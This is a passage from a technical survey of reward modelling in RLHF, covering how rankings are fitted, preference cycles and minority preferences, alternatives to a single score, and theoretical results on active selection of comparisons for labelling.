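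The bound covers only the kinds of difference that occur among the labelled pairs. In the example, the error on those pairs could be zero while both weights were badly wrong, and a policy could then get a high score for a cautious but incorrect answer. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which choosing the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons there are. If the system first subtracts a penalty for poorly covered features, similar to the uncertainty penalties in the previous section, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. They regard this as a theoretical reason for using a KL penalty.

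Deep networks have a weaker guarantee. Sun and colleagues prove that a network fitted on top of fixed representations also converges on the true gaps if the reward varies smoothly, but the guaranteed rate is extremely slow when there are many features. With 4,096 features and a twice-differentiable reward, a million times as many labels would lower the main term of their bound by only about 1%. Real responses probably vary along far fewer directions, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, so the bound is likely much too pessimistic.

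### Rankings as comparisons

A labeller who ranks $K$ responses orders all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, but the resulting comparisons aren't independent evidence. If a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must put A above C. Three separate comparisons of three responses have eight possible outcomes, of which only six are consistent with a ranking. For nine responses, 36 separate comparisons have about 69 billion possible outcomes, of which only 362,880 are consistent with a ranking. One mistake can also affect several comparisons, since a labeller who misreads one of the nine responses may misplace it in up to eight pairs.

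Zhu and colleagues compare two ways to fit a reward model to rankings. One, which Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, splits each ranking into pairs and applies the Bradley–Terry model to each. The other uses the Plackett–Luce model, under which the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those remaining, and so on. For three responses with scores $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$,

$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

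If people rank this way, both methods converge on the right weights, but the second has a smaller error once the dataset is large. Even in the bound for the splitting method, $N$ is the number of rankings, not pairs. InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, and 33,000 is the better guide to how much independent evidence they hold.

### Majorities that form a cycle

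So far every labeller has shared one underlying reward. Suppose instead that a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox: two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

To predict a two-thirds majority, the Bradley–Terry model needs a reward gap of $\log 2$, or 0.69. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this case to show the contradiction. The three gaps would have to add up to $3\log 2$, but for any scores at all,

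$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0$$

If labellers see each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% every time. Its average loss is 0.693, while a model that predicts each pair separately could reach 0.637. A policy trained on these scores would stay at its reference probabilities, just as it would if labellers had no preferences.

The outcome changes if the dataset leaves out a pair. Without comparisons of A and C, the reward model fits the other two pairs perfectly, with A scoring 0.69 above B and B scoring 0.69 above C. It then predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do. Leaving out comparisons of A and B instead makes B the winner, and leaving out comparisons of B and C makes C the winner. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies this dependence on the sampled pairs as a key limitation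 of RLHF. It matters for active query selection because a rule that stopped selecting one of the pairs would determine the winner.

It is less clear how often cycles matter. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, about 6% of draws produced a cycle. They also prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. That result assumes that each person's ranking is a random draw from a model in which no response is overwhelmingly better than the rest, but many real prompts have answers that nearly everyone rejects. One cycle among hundreds of responses may also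 have little effect on a reward model.

Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable loss into one part from representing different responses as the same and another from cycles in majority preferences. A richer representation reduces the first part but can increase the second, because majority preferences among the responses it separates may conflict. On ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, a representation of intermediate size often had the lowest avoidable loss.

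### A slight majority and a strong minority

Suppose that 51% of people slightly prefer A, 49% strongly prefer B, and everyone always picks the response they prefer. A wins 51% of comparisons, so the fitted reward gap is $\log(0.51/0.49)$, or 0.04, in A's favour. Best-of-n ranking returns A every time. A policy that starts at 50% for each response moves only to 51% for A when $\beta = 1$, but to 98% when $\beta = 0.01$. If A's supporters gain 0.1 from their preferred response and B's supporters gain 1 from theirs, B is better by 0.44 per person on average. Swapping the two strengths would leave the labels unchanged, so no fitting method could recover from them which group has the stronger preference.

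Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more realistic version. A chatbot advises school students on applying to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention it less, which greatly harms the minority who need it. Siththaranjan et al. prove that in general no method can recover even the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many there are. Average utility may not be the right target, though, because, as they point out, giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

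When people choose inconsistently, their choices carry some information about how strongly they prefer one option. Suppose 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, and each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, with a gap between the two options of 0.1 for A's supporters and 3 for B's. A's supporters then choose almost at random and B's choose B 95% of the time, so B wins 71% of comparisons. Choices carry little information about strength when the gaps are large, because the probability of choosing the preferred option levels off near 100%. With gaps of 5 for A's supporters and 50 for B's, both groups almost always choose the option they prefer, and A wins 51% of comparisons.

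*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) bounds how far average utility can fall below the best possible when a method learns from comparisons. It assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and uses $b$ to measure how consistently people choose. With $b = 5$, a person who values one response at 1 and the other at 0 picks the first 99% of the time. At that value of $b$, if each person supplies only one comparison, every method has some population for which it achieves at most about 39% of the best possible average utility, even with unlimited people. For large $b$, the best fraction any method can guarantee is about $2/b$, while RLHF and DPO can fall to about $1/b$, and much lower with a limit on KL divergence. These are worst-case results and don't show how far short a method would fall for a typical population.

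When people differ, a single fitted score still has a definite meaning. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if labellers compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank responses by Borda count, the average share of people who prefer a response to each of the alternatives. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. If each person's choice between two colours counts as one contest, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though three of the five people like blue best. Without green among the options, blue would win. More generally, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that adding near-copies of an option can change the winner, so the result depends on the pool of candidate responses as well as on which pairs are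 compared. Labellers can also gain by misreporting. If blue's three supporters falsely ranked red last, blue would win with 6 against green's 5 and red's 4.

### Alternatives to a single score

One repair is to predict each pair directly, with a model that reads both responses and outputs the probability that people prefer the first. Such a model can represent a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy on these predictions by playing it against a rival policy, and looks for

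$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that people prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In the three-group cycle, the solution gives each response a third of the time, and no rival can beat it on average. If one response beats every other by a majority, the solution always gives that response, so it would choose blue in the colour example. Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee on average utility, about $2/b$. In the case of 51% against 49%, however, it still picks A when people choose consistently, because the labels don't record strength.

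The extra flexibility of modeling pairwise probabilities directly requires more data and computation, because sixteen responses have 120 such probabilities but only 15 independent reward gaps. Users may also get different answers to the same question by chance.

A second repair keeps a separate prediction for each response but makes it a distribution. In one version of distributional preference learning, Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a mean $\mu$ and a variance $s^2$ and predict

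$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested the method on a public dataset in which people had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response on 25% of prompts designed to elicit one. A variant that assigns probabilities to a set of fixed reward values did so on 13%, when they scored each response by the lowest 1% of its distribution. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

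A reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response can reveal that people disagree, but it doesn't show who holds which view or recover the strength of preference that comparisons leave out. If the model predicts a mean and variance, it also can't represent a cycle of preferences, because it always favours the response with the higher mean. The spread of scores is not a good guide to which comparisons to label, because it reflects lasting disagreement between people and not the model's uncertainty.

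Developers can also fit separate reward models to different groups, or let the weights depend on information about the labeller, as in the personalised models that Liu and colleagues review. Each group's preferences can then be consistent even if the pooled majorities form a cycle. But splitting the labels evenly among three groups makes Zhu and colleagues' error bound for each group about 1.7 times larger. Developers also need to know which group each labeller belongs to. Gölz and colleagues see no hope of sorting anonymous people into groups when each person supplies only one comparison. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) did separate several consistent orderings from the pooled choices of language models, but researchers can question a language model as often as they like.

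Separate models do not settle how to combine the groups when everyone gets the same policy. MaxMin-RLHF, a proposal that *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions, tries to improve the result for the group that does worst. But the level of each group's scores is arbitrary, and their scale depends on how consistently the group's members choose, so deciding which group does worst requires a further assumption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that MaxMin-RLHF, personalisation and Nash learning make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but that some of this work is not yet settled practice.

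### When the correct order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward models by arguing that choosing good responses requires only the correct order. If the fitted score rises whenever the true reward rises, the best response is the same under both, even if every predicted probability is wrong. The Bradley–Terry model is therefore a convenient way to learn the order, but not the only one. Their alternative ignores how responses were paired. It trains an ordinary classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones and uses its output as the score. In more than 12,000 training runs with simulated labellers, the classifiers generally did better, especially when many labels were wrong, but Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% were wrong.

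Each reward model was judged by the response it picked from 500 candidates, so only the order of the rewards mattered. Training with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between rewards. In the South African example with $\beta = 1$, tripling the gap would raise the Ramaphosa answer from 64% to 93% without changing the order. The defence therefore applies better to best-of-n ranking than to PPO.

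It also assumes that each response has one true reward and that labellers depart from it only through random error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores do rank responses by average utility under a similar condition, that people's differences are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. Such conditions may hold approximately when people check a summary against an article. In the cycle, there is no correct order. In the 51% to 49% case, the correct order depends on whether the aim is to satisfy the majority or to do the most good on average.

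## Rules for choosing the next comparison, and what is proved about them

A selection rule scores every candidate comparison, and the system sends the highest-scoring ones to labellers. Nobody can know in advance how much a labeller's answer will help, so each rule uses a substitute that the system can calculate. Different substitutes often rank the same comparisons differently.

### Outcomes near 50%

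The simplest rule selects the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. If $p$ is the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first response, the rule ranks pairs by the entropy

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit when $p$ is 0.5 and falls to 0 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, choosing the pairs with the highest entropy is the same as choosing those with the smallest reward gaps.

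Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, explain when it is a good idea to choose the comparison with the highest total uncertainty about its result. If every measurement is equally noisy, total uncertainty is model uncertainty plus a constant, so ranking by either gives the same order. With two-way choices, the noise varies between questions, so the two rankings can differ. Houlsby and colleagues cite small demonstrations in which this rule repeatedly chose the noisiest cases.

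### Disagreement within an ensemble

Suppose an ensemble has three members. For one pair of responses, they predict that a labeller will prefer the first with probability 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. For another pair, they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Both sets average 0.5, so the entropy rule ranks the two pairs equally. The variance across the $M$ members separates them:

$$v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m - \bar p)^2$$

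It is 0 for the first pair and 0.107 for the second.

The members can be treated as three hypotheses that start out equally credible. If the labeller prefers the first response in the second pair, Bayes' rule changes their weights from a third each to 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60, and the average prediction rises from 0.50 to 0.71. In the first pair, either answer leaves the weights and the prediction unchanged. In general, an answer in favour of the first response raises the average prediction $\bar p$ by $v/\bar p$, so the variance $v$ measures how much a label would change the prediction for that pair. Asghari and colleagues use this variance to choose the next pair.

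### Expected information gain

Information theory gives a related measure. Let $\theta$ stand for the reward model's unknown parameters and $H$ for entropy. The expected information gain is the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about $\theta$, averaged over the possible answers. Calculating it directly would mean refitting the model for each answer to each candidate question. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by using an equivalent expression that needs only the predicted answers:

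$$H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\big[H[\theta \mid \text{answer}]\big] \;=\; h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} h(p_m)$$

The right-hand side is written for an ensemble. Its first term is the uncertainty of the average prediction, and its second is the average uncertainty of the members' predictions. For the pair on which all three members predict 0.5, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the other pair, the first term is still 1 bit but the second is 0.65 bits, so the gain is 0.35 bits. Houlsby and colleagues call the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. They also give a closed-form approximation for a model that represents uncertainty about a reward gap with a normal distribution, so the method doesn't require an ensemble.

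Variance and information gain usually rank comparisons the same way, but not always. Predictions of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.0067 and a gain of 0.02 bits. Predictions of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.15 have a lower variance, 0.0044, but a higher gain, 0.06 bits. In the second case, the answer assigned these probabilities is unlikely, but it would be strong evidence for the third member.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that BALD can select labels that reduce uncertainty about a model's parameters without improving the predictions that matter. A reward model might have parameters that affect only prompts nobody sends, and BALD would still select comparisons that are informative about them. Targeting the useful predictions requires a description of the inputs the model will be used on.

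Two questions in a batch can supply some of the same information, so adding up their separate gains overstates the total. If a system asks two people about the pair with predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the separate gains add up to 0.71 bits, but the two answers together provide only 0.57 bits. *BatchBALD* (2019) extends the rule to measure the information in a whole batch, so near-duplicate questions count for less.

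### Fisher information

When the reward is linear in fixed features, a formula shows how much each comparison would teach. Let $z$ be the feature difference that the previous section called $\Delta$, a symbol that papers on selection use for a gap in reward. Shen and colleagues apply a standard result for logistic regression, under which the Fisher information in a set of comparisons is

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top$$

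For a large dataset, the inverse of this matrix approximates the covariance of the errors in the fitted weights, so more information means smaller errors. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the two responses are equally likely to be preferred, and $z z^\top$ grows with the square of the difference between them.

With a single feature of weight 1, the responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." might differ by 0.01. Their comparison is almost exactly a coin toss, but it contributes only $0.25 \times 0.01^2$, or 0.000025. If two responses differ by 2, the higher-scoring one has a predicted 88% chance of being preferred, and the comparison contributes 0.42, nearly 17,000 times as much. The contribution peaks at a difference of about 2.4, where that chance is 92%, and falls to 0.005 at a difference of 10. Shen and colleagues compare such lopsided pairs to a chess match between a world champion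 and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

With several features, two answers can differ greatly even when it is uncertain which one the labeler will prefer. One answer might be correct but blunt and the other cautious but wrong, so the difference in their correctness and caution is $z = (1,-1)$. If the two features have similar weights, each answer has a close to 50% chance of being preferred, and the labeler's choice helps show which weight is larger.

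D-optimal design chooses the set of comparisons with the largest determinant of $\mathcal{I}$, which minimises the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie. Suppose the weights for correctness and caution are 0.7 and 0.3. Two comparisons with $z = (1,1)$ give a determinant of zero, because they provide information only about the sum of the weights. Replacing one of them with a pair that differs only in caution raises the determinant to about 0.05. The rule therefore discourages repetition within a batch, whereas ranking pairs one at a time does not.

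The formula requires the true probabilities, so Shen and colleagues substitute the current model's predictions. In one version they add the information from earlier labels, which lowers the value of directions those labels already cover. If uncertainty about the weights follows a normal distribution, maximising this determinant is equivalent to maximising expected information gain. Finding the best subset of a large pool would take too long, so they start from the determinant for the whole pool, calculate how much it would change if each pair in turn counted slightly less, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. A simpler rule leaves out $p(1-p)$ and uses only the features, so it can run before anyone has labelled any pairs.

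Lin and colleagues apply the idea to an entire language model in ActiveDPO. In a linear model, the gradient of the score (how much it would change with each weight) is the feature vector itself. ActiveDPO therefore uses the gradient of DPO's implicit reward in place of features, and selects the pair with the largest value of

$$\|g\|_{V^{-1}} = \sqrt{g^\top V^{-1} g}, \qquad g = \nabla r_\theta(x,y_1) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)$$

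where $V$ adds up $g g^\top$ over the pairs already selected. If $n$ of those pairs had the same $g$, the value is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$, so familiar differences lose priority. The formula has no $p(1-p)$ factor, and a pair with a predictable outcome can still rank highly.

A full gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters, so Lin and colleagues compute it only for a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) and compress it by random projection to, for example, 8,192 numbers. They recalculate gradients once per batch but update $V$ after every selection, so that a batch doesn't fill up with similar pairs. Longer texts tend to have smaller gradients, which would bias the rule towards short responses, so they first scale every gradient to the same magnitude.

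### Choosing who answers

The same mathematics can be used to choose a labeller. Suppose labeller $j$ has reliability $\alpha_j$ and prefers the first response with probability $p = \sigma(\alpha_j\, \eta^\top z)$, where $\eta$ is the list of weights. The Fisher information in one answer is $\alpha_j^2\, p(1-p)\, z z^\top$. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each labeller a separate reliability for each type of prompt and uses D-optimal design to choose the comparison and the labeller together. A system could then send mathematics questions to one labeller and medical questions to another.

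The most reliable labeller isn't always the most informative. With one feature of weight 1 and a difference of 1 between the responses, an answer from a labeller with reliability 1 contributes 0.20 units of information, and an answer from a labeller with reliability 0.5 contributes 0.06. One answer from the first is worth about 3.3 from the second, so the first is better value only if they cost less than 3.3 times as much. With a difference of 4, the first contributes 0.28 and the second contributes 0.42. The more reliable labeller nearly always gives the expected answer, while the other's occasional mistakes help to show how large the difference is. If only the order of the responses matters, the more reliable labeller is still the better choice.

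Developers also have to estimate each labeller's reliability. One labeller's choices determine only the product of reliability and reward gap, so different labellers need to judge overlapping or similar pairs. A person with unusual but consistent preferences can look unreliable under this model, because their answers don't fit the shared reward. If the system then stopped asking such people, the dataset would leave out their views and become more uniform.

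### Dueling bandits

In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. It must balance trying uncertain options against using the ones that already look good. In a dueling bandit, it chooses two options each time and observes only which one wins. For a language model, the options are candidate responses, and the prompt is the context.

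One family of rules uses confidence bounds. Melikidze and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound for each response from their ensemble's mean score $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$:

$$\bar r(x,y) + c\,s(x,y) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar r(x,y) - c\,s(x,y)$$

The developer chooses the multiplier $c$. An optimistic rule favours a response with a high upper bound, because such a response is either good or uncertain enough to be worth testing. Another tested rule, MaxMinLCB, finds for each response the rival against which its lowest plausible chance of winning is smallest. It then selects the response for which that chance is highest, and compares it with that rival.

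Thompson sampling draws one hypothesis at random, according to how credible it is, and acts as if it were true, instead of using bounds. Double Thompson sampling makes two draws, one to choose each response. With an ensemble, each draw picks a member and selects the response that member scores highest. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) describes this as sampling responses according to the probability that they are optimal. If all the members agree on the best response, there is little left to compare for that prompt, even if they disagree widely about the other responses.

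The original algorithm, from *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016), needs no reward model. *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021) describes its steps. The learner records how often each option has beaten every other option and uses those counts to draw a plausible win rate for each pair. It rules out options that are unlikely to be the winner, takes the one that beats the most others in the draw, and draws again to find a challenger. This works even if majority preferences form a cycle. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) reports that with $K$ options and $T$ comparisons, the algorithm's total loss from poor choices grows as $K^2\log T$, provided that no pair is exactly evenly matched. But the algorithm assumes that the same $K$ options recur, whereas most prompts have new responses. An ensemble of reward models can generalize from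 one prompt to another, but this again assumes the Bradley–Terry model.

### The best response, accurate scores or useful training pairs

Suppose a prompt has four candidate responses. A and B have the scores from the earlier ensemble example, and C and D are new.

| Ensemble member | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Second | 2.1 | 2.5 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Third | 1.9 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 |

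If the goal is only to find the best response, the system should compare A with B. Two members rank B first and one ranks A first, so double Thompson sampling can never select C or D. Finding only the best response is a sensible goal if developers will use the reward model for best-of-n ranking.

The members disagree most about C and D. They put the probability that a labeller will prefer C at 95%, 27% and 2%, so the variance rule selects this pair. The label won't affect which of these four responses ranks first, but it may correct a feature that the reward model also uses on other prompts. A reward model that has to score every kind of response needs such corrections.

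Comparing B with C would improve the reward model very little, because all three members predict that B will win easily. Yet the pair may be useful for training a policy with DPO, since it gives a clear example of what to do and what to avoid. Some rules therefore select pairs with large predicted gaps, the opposite of what the entropy rule selects.

Other rules combine aims. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) pairs the current best response with either another strong candidate or the candidate against which the outcome is most uncertain, using an adjustable weight to decide between them. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a rule that filters pairs by uncertainty and then takes those with the largest gap in implicit reward. Comparing these rules by a single measure, such as reward-model accuracy, favours the ones designed to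 improve that measure.

### A limit on regret and on questions

Regret is the total reward a learner loses by not always choosing the best response. In Ji, He and Gu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, a new prompt $x_t$ arrives in each of $T$ rounds, the learner chooses a response $y_t$, and

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_{y} r(x_t,y) - r(x_t,y_t)\Big]$$

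The learner also chooses a second response for comparison, but only the first counts towards regret. The analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. It also assumes that $\Delta$, the smallest gap in reward between a best response and a worse one across all prompts, is greater than zero.

In each round, their algorithm picks a random response as a baseline and finds the response with the highest optimistic estimate against it. It then calculates the uncertainty $\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$ of the pair, the same quantity as in ActiveDPO but with fixed features. If the uncertainty is below a threshold $\Gamma$, the system uses the response and asks nobody. Otherwise it draws the response from its current policy, asks for a comparison and updates the policy. With high probability,

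$$\text{Regret}(T) = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \text{Queries}(T) = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}\right)$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. Neither limit grows with $T$, so the algorithm eventually stops making mistakes and stops requesting comparisons.

The formula for the number of queries can be derived roughly as follows. After $n$ labels in one direction of feature space, the uncertainty there is about $1/\sqrt n$, so it takes about $1/\Gamma^2$ labels to bring it below the threshold $\Gamma$, and about $d/\Gamma^2$ labels to do this in all $d$ directions. The error in an estimated reward gap is at most about $\sqrt d$ times the uncertainty, so Ji and colleagues set $\Gamma$ to about $\Delta/\sqrt d$ to keep the error below $\Delta$. Any inferior response has a reward at least $\Delta$ below the best, so the chosen response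 must be one of the best. Substituting this threshold into $d/\Gamma^2$ gives $d^2/\Delta^2$.

The numbers are far too large to be useful for setting a labelling budget. With 4,096 features and $\Delta = 1$, the expression is 17 million before constants, while InstructGPT used about 33,000 rankings. A pair of near-paraphrases with a reward gap of 0.01 would make it 10,000 times larger. The developer also has to know $\Delta$ in advance or find a suitable value by trial and error. And the theorem doesn't show that the algorithm needs fewer labels than random selection. Ji and colleagues compare the algorithm with asking for a label in every round, and with an earlier algorithm whose limits grow with the number of possible responses. Under Zhu and colleagues' bound for a fixed set of labels, about $d/\Delta^2$ labels would bring the typical error down to $\Delta$. That is fewer labels, but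 the bound covers only the kinds of pair in the dataset, whereas Ji and colleagues' limit applies to whatever response the algorithm chooses.

They say that the theorem doesn't cover their practical method, ADPO. ADPO measures confidence by the gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses. It asks a person to label the pair when the gap is below a threshold, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction as if it were a label. The printed formula reverses the inequality, but the text and results make the intention clear. ADPO is in effect the 50% rule with a cut-off, and it can't separate label noise from model uncertainty.

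### Labels needed to order every pair

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim instead to predict the better response in every pair of a fixed pool, with error probability at most $\delta$. They argue that the size of an uncertainty matters less than whether it leaves the winner in doubt. Suppose the estimated gap is $2 \pm 1.5$ for one pair and $0.1 \pm 0.4$ for another. A rule based only on the interval's width would choose the first pair, although its winner is already clear. Their greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error, which gives −0.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so it chooses the second.

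This rule resembles the 50% rule, but it doesn't waste labels on paraphrases. Two nearly identical responses have a small feature difference, so both the estimated gap and the margin of error are small. The rule gives priority to pairs that differ in substance but are about equally good.

For a second, more elaborate algorithm, Zhao and Jun prove a limit that depends on how difficult the particular pool is. Let $\lambda$ describe how the system divides its labels among the pairs, and let $H(\lambda)$ be the Fisher information in an average label under that division. The difficulty is

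$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{z}\; \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(\eta^\top z)^2}$$

The numerator is the variance of a pair's estimated gap, and the denominator is the square of its true gap. So $\rho^*$ is the difficulty of the hardest pair when the system divides its labels as well as possible. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the algorithm needs a number of labels proportional to $\rho^*$, plus terms that depend mainly on $d$. Zhao and Jun also prove that no method with the same guarantee can do much better on the $\rho^*$ part. $\rho^*$ is at most about 2.8 times their lower bound if no true reward gap exceeds 3, and at most about 19 times if gaps can reach 5.

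The saving is easy to see in a worked example with $d$ pairs, each depending on a separate feature. All the gaps are 1 except one, which is a small number $\varepsilon$. A rule that uses only the width of each interval spreads its labels evenly and needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The greedy rule settles the easy pairs quickly and concentrates on the hard one, for a total of about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. Random selection would also spread its labels evenly, so active selection has a theoretical advantage over it here. But about half of the greedy rule's labels would go to a single pair on which a mistake loses only 0.1 of reward, so the advantage matters less if the aim is good output rather than the correct order for every pair.

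The terms that depend on $d$ are also very large. The more elaborate algorithm begins with a warm-up stage, and with 4,096 features its formula would require hundreds of billions of labels. For realistic models, the principle behind the greedy rule is useful but the guaranteed number of labels is not.

### Exploration with a KL penalty

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies collecting comparisons online. It measures regret by the full RLHF objective, which includes both the reward and the KL penalty.

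Li and Yan first show how an optimistic method can choose uninformative comparisons. In their example, one response has a reward of 1 and two others have a reward of 0. An earlier algorithm called VPO encourages responses whose reward is uncertain relative to a fixed policy, and the fixed policy here favours the good response. If the first few samples miss that response, the gap between its reward and that of the other two stays uncertain. VPO then makes the two poor responses more probable and compares them with each other, which doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy remains poor for $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward the model allows and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.02$, a value they cite from InstructGPT, that is more than $10^{21}$ rounds.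 The example is artificial, but it shows that uncertainty about two responses isn't a good enough reason to compare them with each other.

Their own algorithm measures uncertainty relative to the previous policy, then compares a response from the new policy with one from the previous policy. The comparison therefore tests the gap that prompted the exploration. They prove that regret grows no faster than

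$$T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

multiplied by a factor that is polynomial, not exponential, in the number of possible responses and the reward limit. The result also assumes that the reference policy doesn't strongly favour responses that people like much less. Here every round uses a label, so $T$ is also the number of comparisons. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the exponent is about one half, and halving the average regret takes about four times as many labels. When $\beta = 1$, the exponent is two thirds and it takes eight times as many. Earlier algorithms had an exponent of one half, but with a factor that could grow exponentially in $r_{\max}/\beta$. Li and Yan conjecture that removing that factor always requires a slower rate.

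The proof covers a single prompt and assumes that a separate reward is learned for each response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token responses, so a bound that grows with the number of responses is almost uninformative for a real language model. Practical systems depend on generalising between similar responses, which the analysis leaves out.

### How well the assumptions fit language models

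Ji and colleagues and Zhao and Jun assume that the features are known and fixed, which is reasonable if developers freeze the language model and train only a final linear layer. Even then, the size of $d$ is a problem. Liu and colleagues list feature vectors ranging from 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 in GPT-3, so $d^2$ ranges from about 590,000 to 151 million. If developers train the whole network, the features change, and a calculation of which directions earlier labels covered becomes outdated. ActiveDPO allows for this by recalculating its gradients. To support the method, Lin and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in an estimated reward gap for very wide, fully connected networks. They argue that the conclusion extends to the transformers used as language models, but the proof does not cover them.

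All three sets of guarantees also assume that a single reward function explains everyone's choices, usually in the form of the Bradley–Terry model for language models. If majority preferences form a cycle, more labels can make the ensemble's members agree on scores that are still wrong, so low variance doesn't show that the scores are right. Asghari and colleagues' experiments can't test this problem, because their simulated labeller calculates two scores and draws its choice from the Bradley–Terry formula. Data generated this way can't contain cycles or differences between groups of people.

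The remaining assumption is that labels are independent once the system has chosen the pair. Active selection complicates the statistics because earlier answers influence which pairs are chosen next. Zhao and Jun's confidence bound doesn't cover this dependence, so their more elaborate algorithm first chooses all its comparisons, then collects a new label for each and fits the final model to the new labels. Labels from the same person are also likely to share that person's habits, such as a preference for long answers. If 100 labels from one person have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, they estimate an average only about as precisely as 9 independent labels would. An AI judge can have the same bias throughout a dataset, in which case more labels reduce the estimated uncertainty but not the bias.

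## Experiments with human labellers

The guarantees in the previous section assume that the probability of a labeller preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their rewards. Real labellers also misread, get tired, take shortcuts and disagree about what a good answer is. Experiments with people show how much these problems affect the trained model, and are the only way to test whether active query selection saves labellers' time.

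### Robots, games and text

Christiano and colleagues began with tasks whose results they could check. These were eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, each with a built-in reward that the researchers hid from the learning agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them.

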